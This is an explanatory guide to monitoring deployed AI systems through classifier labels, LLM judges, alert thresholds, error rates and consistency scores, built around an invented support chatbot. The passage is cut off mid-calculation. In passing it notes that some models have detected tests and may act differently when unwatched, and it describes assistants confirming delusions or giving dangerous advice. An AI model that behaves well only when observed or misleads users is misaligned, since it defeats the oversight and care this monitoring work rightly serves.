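# Monitoring deployed AI systems with automatic labels, consistency scores and alert thresholds

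## What is monitored, and what labels, scores and alerts are

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what the system does while people use it. A busy system produces far more text than its operator can read, so software reads each output first and assigns it a category or a number. The software alerts a person only when an output, or a trend across many outputs, crosses a limit the operator has set.

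### One reply on its way through

In this invented example, a company's customer-support assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model, gives 1,000,000 replies a day. One reply in a thousand (0.1%) contains harmful wrong advice. A customer asks whether she can open a swollen power bank and take out the battery herself, and the assistant tells her to go ahead.

The company's software first logs the exchange. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for records of what software does. Its *Gen AI* document lists standard fields for the messages, the conversation and the model that answered. It also warns that the messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and support desk messages almost certainly do.

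The reply then goes to a classifier, which is any model that assigns labels, either one trained for the purpose or a general language model given written instructions. A label is a category, in this case "harmful advice" or "acceptable". The software may also compute a score, which is a number that measures, for instance, how likely the advice is to be harmful or how well the reply agrees with the company's safety manual. A score that measures agreement is called a consistency score. Often the label only records whether the score passed a chosen threshold, but it is useful to store both. OpenTelemetry keeps separate fields for them because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one scoring system and "not relevant" in another.

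Next, the software compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the company has decided to act. The battery reply scored above the threshold, so the software flags it. If the score had been lower, the software would not have flagged the reply, and probably nobody would have looked at it again. The day's count includes every reply, flagged or not, and the company tracks the daily share of flagged replies on a chart.

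### Why tests before release leave a gap

The company tested the assistant before launch. If its staff asked 2,000 questions and the assistant failed on one in a thousand, they would get two harmful replies on average, but they would have about a one in seven chance (0.999 to the power of 2,000, or 13.5%) of seeing none. This assumes that staff ask the same kinds of questions as customers, which they probably don't.

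*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also describes some problems with testing before release that a bigger test would not solve. Most of these tests take place in controlled settings. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

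Test results can also measure something other than what the operator wants to know. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), automated graders rated an updated GPT-5 model as behaving as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 conversations about mental health. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for their difficulty and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 8% is therefore a failure rate on hard cases and doesn't measure how many users get a bad reply in a week. OpenAI still runs such tests, partly because problems this rare are hard to measure in live traffic alone.

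### What counts as monitoring

Software teams monitored their products long before modern AI, but Rao and colleagues judge that the older tools cover only a small part of what an advanced AI system needs, and that the field still lacks common terms. They propose some in NIST AI 800-4, a report the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. They define "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not. They include only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so a pilot of the support assistant with fifty customers would count, but a survey of how many firms use chatbots would not.

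They divide monitoring into six categories. The last column of this table applies each one to the support assistant.

| Category | Question | What labels and scores could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Much: the share of replies with the label "harmful advice", or agreement with the manual |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Little: delays and outages show up in server logs |
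| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Some: labels for flattery or rudeness, though not for what the customer understood |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Some: labels for attempts to manipulate the assistant |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws, standards and rules? | Some: labels for replies that break a written rule |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Very little: most effects occur outside the log |

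Labels, scores and alerts are best suited to monitoring functionality. But the practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted said they often lack a baseline for comparison, a threshold for how much deviation should trigger a review, and a reliable set of correct answers to check the software against. The problem is more fundamental in security, because a system that behaves well only while someone is watching would still receive good labels.

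For its report, the NIST team began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for the NIST AI Consortium. It then followed citations and suggestions until it had 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into categories. The first draft of those categories drew partly on the output of three language models that the team had prompted with paper abstracts. The report is therefore a good guide to what practitioners found difficult in mid-2025, but the team did not measure how well any monitoring method works.

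### One reply or a rate, before delivery or after

An alert is a notice sent to a responsible person. The flag on the battery reply could trigger one by itself, and ideally somebody would then call the customer. A change in a rate can also trigger an alert. Suppose a new version of the assistant doubles the share of harmful replies to 0.2%. With the classifier described below, daily flags would rise from 1,899 to about 2,800. Each new flag would look much like yesterday's, so a reviewer who took them one at a time could easily miss the change. But a single piece of lethal advice among a million replies would not visibly change the daily rate.

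Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, monitors both individual conversations and patterns across many of them, as *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. Classifiers check individual conversations for particular harms. A separate process summarises interactions and analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign.

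Operators also choose whether to check a reply before or after delivery. A check before delivery can hold a reply back. Anthropic's classifiers run during a conversation and can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Such checks have to be fast and use little compute, and each false alarm disrupts a harmless request. A check after delivery can use a slower classifier and compare the reply with thousands of others, but by then the customer has read the advice and may have acted on it.

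How much the timing of a flag matters depends on what the operator wants to claim. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose a measure of how well a system prevents fraud that uses faked video or voices. A system gets no credit for flagging the fraud after the victim has complied. Similarly, if the support assistant's classifier catches 900 harmful replies before delivery, the company can withhold them, but if it catches them overnight, after they have been sent, the company has to call back 900 customers.

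### Counting the errors

Now give the classifier some error rates, also invented. It catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones. On an average day this happens:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable reply | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

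Four of the measures that people use for classifiers are simple fractions from this table:

- **Prevalence** is the true share of outputs that have the problem: 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- **Recall** is the share of problem outputs that the classifier flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of acceptable outputs that the classifier flags: 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%.
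- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that really have the problem: 900 of 1,899, or about 47%.

People easily confuse the last two because both are calculated from the same 999 mistakes. A false positive rate of 0.1% means that one acceptable reply in a thousand gets flagged, not that one flag in a thousand is wrong. Because there are so many acceptable replies, the share of flags that are wrong can be much higher than 0.1%.

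In a real deployment, the company would see only the bottom row, which shows how many replies the classifier flagged and how many it passed. To learn how many in each group were harmful, it would need qualified people to read and label some of the replies.

Accuracy, the share of all replies that the classifier labels correctly, is close to useless for a problem this rare. This classifier is right 99.89% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

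The fifth measure, AUROC, describes the scores before anyone has set a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

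The table shows that the AUROC is between 0.899 and 0.9999. In 90% × 99.9% = 89.9% of pairs of one harmful and one acceptable reply, the classifier flags the harmful reply and passes the acceptable one, so the order is right. In 10% × 0.1% = 0.01% of pairs, it does the reverse, so the order is wrong. In the remaining pairs, about 10%, both replies fall on the same side of the threshold, and the counts don't show which has the higher score.

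Prevalence does not affect AUROC, because each draw takes one reply from each group, however large the groups are. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still have poor precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of about 0.88, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised roughly twelve false alerts for every true one.

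### Why a good classifier is wrong in half its flags

Acceptable replies outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. A tiny share of a huge group can be as large as nearly all of a small group, and in the example 0.1% of 999,000 slightly exceeds 90% of 1,000. Written generally:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses this formula under the heading of the base-rate fallacy, the habit of judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the condition is. Keeping the classifier as it is and changing only the prevalence gives these daily figures, rounded:

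| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Below 1% the number of false flags hardly moves, while the true ones fall away.

The first row roughly matches many tests, which contain as many harmful cases as harmless ones. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for safety, used balanced sets and warns that precision on them overstates precision in deployment, so it also reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. The last row is also realistic. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts. It compares detecting such messages to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test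 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The formula assumes that the two error rates stay the same when the traffic changes, but they may not, because some harmless outputs look much more like problems than others do. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the mix of harmless sessions alone changed one detector's precision by a factor of three.

A precision of 47% can still be worth a lot. Before the flag, a reply has one chance in a thousand of being harmful; after it, nearly one in two. A team that reads all 1,899 flagged replies finds 900 harmful ones, and to find as many by reading at random it would have to get through about 900,000. A company that wants better precision should look first at the false positive rate. Perfect recall would lift precision only to 50%, whereas halving the false positive rate would lift it to 64%. (Where to set the threshold, which trades one against the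 other, is a question of its own.)

Writing the formula in terms of odds shows why. The ratio of true to false flags equals the ratio of harmful to acceptable replies times the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. For the support assistant, these two ratios are 1/999 and 900, which gives about 0.9 true flags for each false one.

Published results suggest that 900 is an optimistic figure for that last ratio. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models spot wrong or invented references. If 2% of references were bad, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini caught fewer bad references, but its flags would be right more often because it wrongly flagged far fewer good ones. From these figures, recall divided by the false positive rate works out to about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini. Checking citations may well be harder than spotting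 dangerous advice about batteries, but a classifier with a ratio of 5 would be right in about one flag out of 200 on the support assistant's traffic.

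## Assigning classification labels to outputs

The good error rates of the support assistant's classifier are assumed for the example. A real company has to decide what it wants to count and then measure its classifier's error rates. The usual order is to define the labels, decide what gets a label, choose a classifier, build a gold set (outputs labeled by qualified people), test the classifier on that set, release the classifier, and test it again after every change of model, prompt or policy.

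### Writing the definitions

"Harmful advice" sounds clear until two people have to apply it to the same reply. A usable definition therefore needs a list of borderline cases, with a decision on each. The company might define harmful advice as wrong advice that could injure someone or damage property if a customer followed it, and then settle cases like these, all invented:

| Reply | Label | Reason |
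|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer to open a swollen power bank | Harmful advice | She could start a fire |
| Gives the wrong opening hours for the repair shop | Acceptable | Wrong, but nobody gets hurt |
| Explains how to change a fuse but leaves out the manual's instruction to unplug the device | Harmful advice | The omission creates the danger |
| Wishes the customer luck with her plan to charge a damaged battery overnight | Harmful advice | Agreeing with a dangerous plan counts as advice |
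| Writes a requested short story in which a character opens a battery | Acceptable | A reader would not take it as an instruction |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) includes label definitions that run to several pages. It studies conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might lead people into false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Three label schemes cover these problems, and four more cover circumstances that may make them worse, such as emotional attachment to the assistant. Each has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. The label is "mild" if a user asks whether 5G masts cause COVID and the assistant replies that people are still debating it, and "severe" if the assistant confirms a delusion as fact.

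The definitions also exclude some cases, such as role-play and faulty code. Where two schemes could cover the same case, the definitions specify which one applies. For example, telling a user that he definitely has ADHD counts as distorting his picture of reality, and the definitions for value judgments exclude it.

To find the boundaries, the team grouped summaries of real conversations, then prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to invent cases for a researcher to rate until the boundaries seemed clear. A support company could do the same in an afternoon, although invented cases may miss some of the odd things customers write.

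Careful definitions also let a company share labels across several AI products. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, write visit notes and draft discharge instructions. The model leaves out information only occasionally in each task, so the pattern becomes clear only when the hospital counts the omissions from all three together. It can do this only if the three teams use the same label for missing information.

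### Reply, conversation or session

The company also has to decide what to label. Labelling each reply makes it easy to hold back a reply or call a customer, but the meaning of a reply can depend on the message before it. "Yes, go ahead" is fine if the customer asked about restarting a router, but dangerous if they asked about opening a battery. The classifier should therefore read the earlier messages even if it only labels the latest reply.

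Some problems become visible only over a whole conversation. In a post about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages. Sharma and colleagues label whole conversations for a similar reason, and their definitions take into account how often a pattern recurs. The software can't assign such a label until it has processed most of the conversation. For an AI agent that can issue refunds or change accounts, the label may have to cover the entire session, including the agent's actions, because every step of a fraudulent refund could look routine.

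The choice of unit also changes the rate. For the same traffic, OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of the people active in a given week. In the invented example, if each conversation had five replies and at most one was harmful, a rate of 0.1% of replies would be 0.5% of conversations. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit, and comparing two products that use different units is even harder.

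### A trained classifier or an LLM judge

A small trained classifier learns the policy from labelled examples and stores it only in its parameters. An LLM judge is a general language model that labels another system's outputs, reading the written policy along with each reply. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) names Llama Guard and Granite Guardian as examples of trained safety classifiers, and says LLM judges are popular because people can flexibly specify what the judges should look for.

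| | Small trained classifier | LLM judge with a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per reply, but people must first label the training examples | Higher per reply, because the model reads the policy every time |
| Delay | Usually short enough for a check before delivery | Usually longer, so better suited to a check after delivery |
| Changing the policy | New examples and new training | A new prompt |
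| Known biases | Repeats mistakes and gaps in the training examples | Can depend on the order of answers, superficial wording or which model wrote the text |

The cost of an LLM judge is easy to estimate. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the judge Pinterest uses to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Its policy prompt takes about 3,000 tokens (word fragments). If the support company's policy is equally long and each exchange adds 400 tokens, labeling a million replies a day takes 3.4 billion tokens. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recorded April 2026 list prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens across 21 judges. At those prices the company would pay between $510 and $17,000 a day, before any discount for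 sending the same policy repeatedly.

Pinterest labels a daily sample instead of everything, which avoids most of this cost. A sample is enough to measure a rate, but it wouldn't find the customer with the swollen power bank. Pinterest's labels don't trigger any action against content or users.

Screening conversations with a cheap model before sending them to an expensive one can also save money. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen about 1.5 million conversations and passed only 110,233, or 7.35%, to the larger Claude Opus 4.5. However, any conversation the screener wrongly discards never reaches the larger model. When the team ran both stages on 5,000 conversations, the screener discarded about 12% of those that received at least one "moderate" or "severe" label from the full classifiers. If the support company put a screener with that miss rate in front of its classifier,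 and the two made mistakes independently, the company would catch about 790 of the 1,000 harmful replies instead of 900.

For the support assistant, it would probably make sense to run a trained classifier on every reply and an LLM judge on the suspicious ones. But a new policy is much easier to try out with a judge. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, point out that a new prompt can change a model's decisions in seconds, while retraining a global workforce of reviewers is slow and expensive. Because a prompt can change decisions so quickly, it is also easy to change a metric by accident.

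### Building the gold set

Specialists with extensive training in Pinterest's policies label each item in its gold set and settle disagreements. Tian and colleagues rank these specialists below the people who write the policy but above experienced reviewers, with ordinary reviewers and language models at the bottom. Because specialists are expensive, Pinterest keeps the set small and chooses its contents carefully.

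Pinterest's set of adult content includes similar numbers of violating and acceptable items. To measure how varied a set is, the team uses software that sorts images into 256 groups by visual content, then counts how many groups appear in the set. Another model estimates how likely each new item is to resemble those already in the set, and specialists prioritize labeling the unfamiliar ones. Each version of the set stays fixed after publication, so the team can repeat an old test exactly.

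The support company would have trouble finding enough harmful replies. It would need about 200 to measure a recall of 90% to within about four percentage points, and staff reading at random would have to go through about 200,000 replies to find them. They would instead use complaints, replies that an early classifier flagged and examples they made up. This makes the job feasible, but the set would contain few of the harmful replies that customers didn't complain about and the classifier didn't flag, so the measured recall would probably be too high.

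Customer ratings are a poor substitute for classification labels. In Sharma and colleagues' feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A customer might also give a high rating to clear, friendly instructions for opening a battery, even though following them could be dangerous.

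To estimate the false positive rate, the company should also have people check a large random sample of replies. A gold set full of borderline cases would overstate the rate, because the classifier wrongly flags more acceptable replies there than in ordinary traffic. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 acceptable replies has a 37% chance of containing no false flags. Even if the company found no false flags in 3,000 acceptable replies, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

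### Agreement beyond chance

Before testing software against the gold set, the company should check whether its own experts agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading when the problem is rare. Suppose two people each label the same 1,000 replies:

| | Second person flags it | Second person passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person flags it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First person passes it | 5 | 985 | 990 |
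| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 replies, or 99%. But at least one of them flagged 15 replies, and they agreed on only five of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people agree on 99% of the replies, and each flags 1%. If they flagged replies at random, they would both flag 0.01% and both pass 98.01%, so they would agree on 98.02%. Kappa is then (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. Their agreement is therefore about halfway between what chance would produce (a kappa of 0) and perfect agreement (a kappa of 1).

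Kappa also depends on how common the problem is. Compared with the true labels, the support assistant's classifier has a kappa of 0.62 on a normal day's traffic. The same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a kappa of 0.90 on a test set in which half the replies were harmful. Kappa is therefore useful for comparing raters on the same items, but not results from sets with different shares of harmful replies.

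Reviewers with a high kappa can still all assign the wrong label. Pinterest measures agreement between reviewers separately from agreement with the gold set. Tian and colleagues treat low agreement between reviewers as a sign of an unclear policy or poor training. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the gold set, they have probably all misunderstood the same rule and need retraining on it.

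### How often LLM judges are wrong

Norman and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges with human labels on three public test sets and collected about 541,000 judgments. In most of these tests, a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 such comparisons, the judges agreed with people about 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

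Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to correcting for chance, which seems to explain only part of it. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain much of the remaining difference, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people labelled as ties and kappa seems to include them. Either way, readers can learn little from a vendor's claim of "85% agreement" unless the vendor also explains which items it counted.

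The results varied a lot between test sets. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise objectively correct answers. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A company is better off testing a few candidates on its own gold set, if it can, than choosing a judge from a public ranking. For the same reason, Kellogg and colleagues want judges to be validated separately for every quality they assess. A judge that reliably spots rudeness may be poor at spotting dangerous advice.

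Pinterest's test is closer to monitoring, because each labeller decides whether a single item breaks a policy. Tian and colleagues report the results as differences, in percentage points, from one non-expert human reviewer:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt for few false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
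| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the language models match a single non-expert. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt does match the person in accuracy, but its false positive rate is 16.5 percentage points higher. Gemini's false positive rate exceeds the person's by so much that it must have flagged nearly half of the acceptable items or more. The gold set deliberately includes difficult cases, so these rates would be lower on ordinary content, but they would have to fall more than a hundredfold to reach 0.1%.

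The two GPT-5 rows show the same model with different prompts. Changing the prompt moved recall by almost 24 points and the false positive rate by 17, so a figure for GPT-5's accuracy as a classifier means little unless the prompt is specified. Dobi and colleagues later found that a majority vote of three language-model labels closed most of the remaining gap to a single human reviewer.

Some biases depend on how the company uses the judge. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B strongly favoured answers in one position, with the first position's share of wins 19 points away from an even split. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was 0.2 points. Operators avoid this problem if the judge labels replies one at a time, but it returns if the judge compares replies from an old and a new version of the assistant. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders.

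Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for long answers in any of the 21 judges, although earlier studies had found it to be a serious problem. They tested for it with only one set of instructions, however. Other biases could affect single labels too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) cites work in which LLM safety judges changed their verdicts after superficial edits, and other work in which models recognised and preferred their own writing. The support company could therefore benefit from trying a judge from a different developer than its assistant's.

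### When the same reply gets two different labels

An LLM judge can also give different labels to the same reply on different runs, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Norman and colleagues cite tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature one.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop a judge model's verdicts from varying between runs. Ayyagari had four judges compare the same pairs of answers ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed model version. On 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard test set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. Ayyagari suspects that the cause is how cloud services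 group and distribute requests, but did not test this. All four judges ran on the same Google platform.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the support assistant, because choosing between two good answers is often a close call, whereas most support replies are plainly harmless. The invented classifier flags only 0.19% of replies, so even if two runs flagged entirely different replies, no more than 0.38% would change their label. The company should worry about borderline replies, because whether a doubtful reply about a battery gets a flag could depend on when the software checked it.

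Random label changes affect totals less, because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. When Ayyagari used Gemini's verdicts to rank ten models, the top group contained the same models in all ten runs, for every group size tested. With the noisier Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict makes labels more consistent but costs more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, across 29 tasks, the majority needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Judging every support reply 11 times would raise the daily bill to between $5,610 and $187,000, so repetition only makes sense for doubtful cases. It also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. Qwen 3 8B, for example, strongly preferred one position, yet it was among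 the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

Software can also fail to read the judge's answer. In one of Ayyagari's early trials, it could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text answers, so he made the judge fill in a fixed form. If the support company's software counted an unreadable answer as "acceptable", it would miss harmful replies without anyone noticing. A fixed form does not ensure that the judge's score matches its reasoning, however. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 after preliminary tests in which Sonnet's score frequently failed to match its own written reasoning. It is worth having someone read a few dozen explanations next to their labels before release.

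### Release and retesting

At Pinterest, a new metric goes live only after the language model's labels agree closely enough with the majority vote of three people. The required level of agreement depends on the policy. After release, people continue to check a random subset of each day's sample. The software stores the prompt, policy and model versions with every label, so people can later tell whether a jump in the metric came from the content or from a new prompt.

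Tian and colleagues report that replacing three human reviewers with a language model cut costs by a factor of more than 30 and made labelling ten times faster. Dobi and colleagues report a smaller cost reduction of "more than ten times" compared with a human-only review process. Neither figure compares a language model with a small trained classifier.

Pinterest then tests the labeller in two ways. It runs the same model and prompt on an old, fixed version of the gold set, where a worse result points to a technical fault or an unannounced change in the model. It also runs them on the newest items, where a worse result suggests the content has changed in ways the labeller can't handle. Staying on one model version helps, but only while the provider offers it. During Ayyagari's study, the platform withdrew an older Gemini model he had planned to test.

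A policy change requires more work because it makes the gold set out of date. Pinterest's specialists relabel the existing items under the new rules and compare the old and new labels to see how many items move from "acceptable" to "violating" or back. The team then tests its reviewers and models against the new labels only.

If the support company decides to also count wrong advice about warranties as harmful, the number of flags will jump that day, even if the assistant behaves exactly as before. The company could relabel the previous few weeks under the new policy so that the counts before and after the change are comparable. Dobi and colleagues do this periodically.

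### Two developers label real conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their seven schemes to conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% of conversations were labelled "severe" for their potential to distort someone's picture of reality. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

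To test the labels, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven schemes, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the test also can't show how often a second person would have disagreed with the first.

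There is a bigger problem with the rarest labels. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly labelled just 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screener as "severe", that alone would produce about 1,100. A test on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, can't rule out an error rate of 1%. The true rate could be close to the measured one or far below it, and the screener's misses could push it the other way. (There are ways to correct a rate for label errors, but they need good estimates of those errors.)

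OpenAI's schemes describe both the signs of distress in a user's messages and what a good or bad response looks like. In addition to its estimates for psychosis and mania, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One person can show several signs, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

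OpenAI had much more expert help than Sharma and colleagues. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. Yet these reviewers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which would mean a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the responses were desirable. OpenAI did not report how often its software and the clinicians agreed on which users showed signs of distress, so the quality of the 0.15% estimates is hard to judge. OpenAI describes all these rates as its current best estimates and warns that later ones may not be comparable because the schemes will change.

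### What a label leaves out

A classifier with only two labels doesn't record how severe a harmful reply is. Of the 900 harmful replies that the support classifier catches, some could cause a house fire and others might damage a phone case, but each adds one to the daily count. Severity levels help, but raters disagree most easily about replies near the boundaries between levels. The company could keep the two labels and have a person rate the severity of only the flagged replies.

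A label also doesn't show what happened after the conversation. The customer may have ignored the advice or opened the battery that evening. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm. They also looked for direct evidence, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written, and found signs of a harmful action in 0.018% of conversations. They expect the true share to be higher, because people who regret following advice may never come back and say so.

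A single final label hides disagreement between experts. If two specialists call a reply harmful and one calls it acceptable, the gold set usually records "harmful", just as it would if all three had agreed. A classifier that agrees with the third specialist gets the same penalty as one that misses an obvious danger. Storing each specialist's vote takes almost no extra effort and lets the company report results separately for clear and disputed cases. Pinterest's specialists often find that supposed false positives are borderline rather than harmless, and the team uses these cases to clarify its prompts and policies.

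The company's scheme also has no label for unexpected problems. If the assistant starts giving out customers' home addresses to other customers, the classifier will label those replies "acceptable" because they contain no harmful advice about a product. An extra label such as "other problem" may catch some of these cases if an LLM judge assigns it, but a trained classifier will have few examples to learn it from. Finding the rest requires methods that don't start from a list of labels.

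## Scoring the consistency of outputs

A consistency score measures how well a reply agrees with something else, such as a second answer to the same question. It doesn't require a list of labels, so it can catch kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to define, but only if those mistakes produce a disagreement.

### Four kinds of consistency

People use the word "consistency" for at least four different comparisons:

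| What the software compares | What the company needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one prompt | A way to rerun the assistant, and software that recognises when two answers mean the same thing | Often 5 to 10 extra answers per reply, plus the comparisons |
| A reply and a source text | A reliable source, such as the product manual, and a way to find the right passage | One check per claim, but no extra answers |
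| Stated reasoning and action | A log of both | About one call to an LLM judge |
| Answers to fixed test prompts over time | A set of prompts and the earlier answers | One run of the set per test, however busy the assistant is |

Most of the research concerns repeated answers. The other three kinds are easier to explain.

Software often checks a reply against a source text with a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another (if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicts it, or does neither. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which software extracts the claims from a reply and tests whether the source entails each one. This finds only claims that the source doesn't support. If a reply explains how to change a fuse but omits the manual's instruction to unplug the device, it would pass because the manual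 supports every sentence in it. To catch the omission, the company would also have to test whether the reply contains every warning in the relevant passage.

An AI agent's actions can contradict its reasoning. For example, an agent that handles refunds might write that a customer's warranty has expired and then approve the refund. An LLM judge could rate the match between the reasoning and the action from 1 to 5 without information about which was right. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute that takes less compute. It asks a model for a direct answer and for an answer after step-by-step reasoning, then measures how similar the two answers are. Neither method catches an agent that misreads the purchase date, reasons correctly from the wrong date and acts on its conclusion.

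For the fourth kind, the company could put the same 500 questions to the assistant every week and compare the answers with the stored ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated testing because an agent can become less reliable without anyone noticing, as conditions change from those of the original test. The company should first run its questions twice on the same day. If 3% of the answers change meaning between those runs, a change of 4% a week later is no cause for alarm.

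### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Earlier measures compared the exact wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) divides the calculation into three steps.

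1. The software puts the same question to the model several times. Farquhar and colleagues use ten answers. The temperature has to be above zero, because otherwise the answers would hardly vary.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "Don't open it, take it to a recycling point" entails "Don't open it", but not the other way round, so these two go into different groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how to avoid comparing every pair: the software compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
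3. It calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a customer asks how long to hold down the reset button on her router. In ten runs, the assistant says ten seconds seven times, thirty seconds twice and one minute once. The entropy is then

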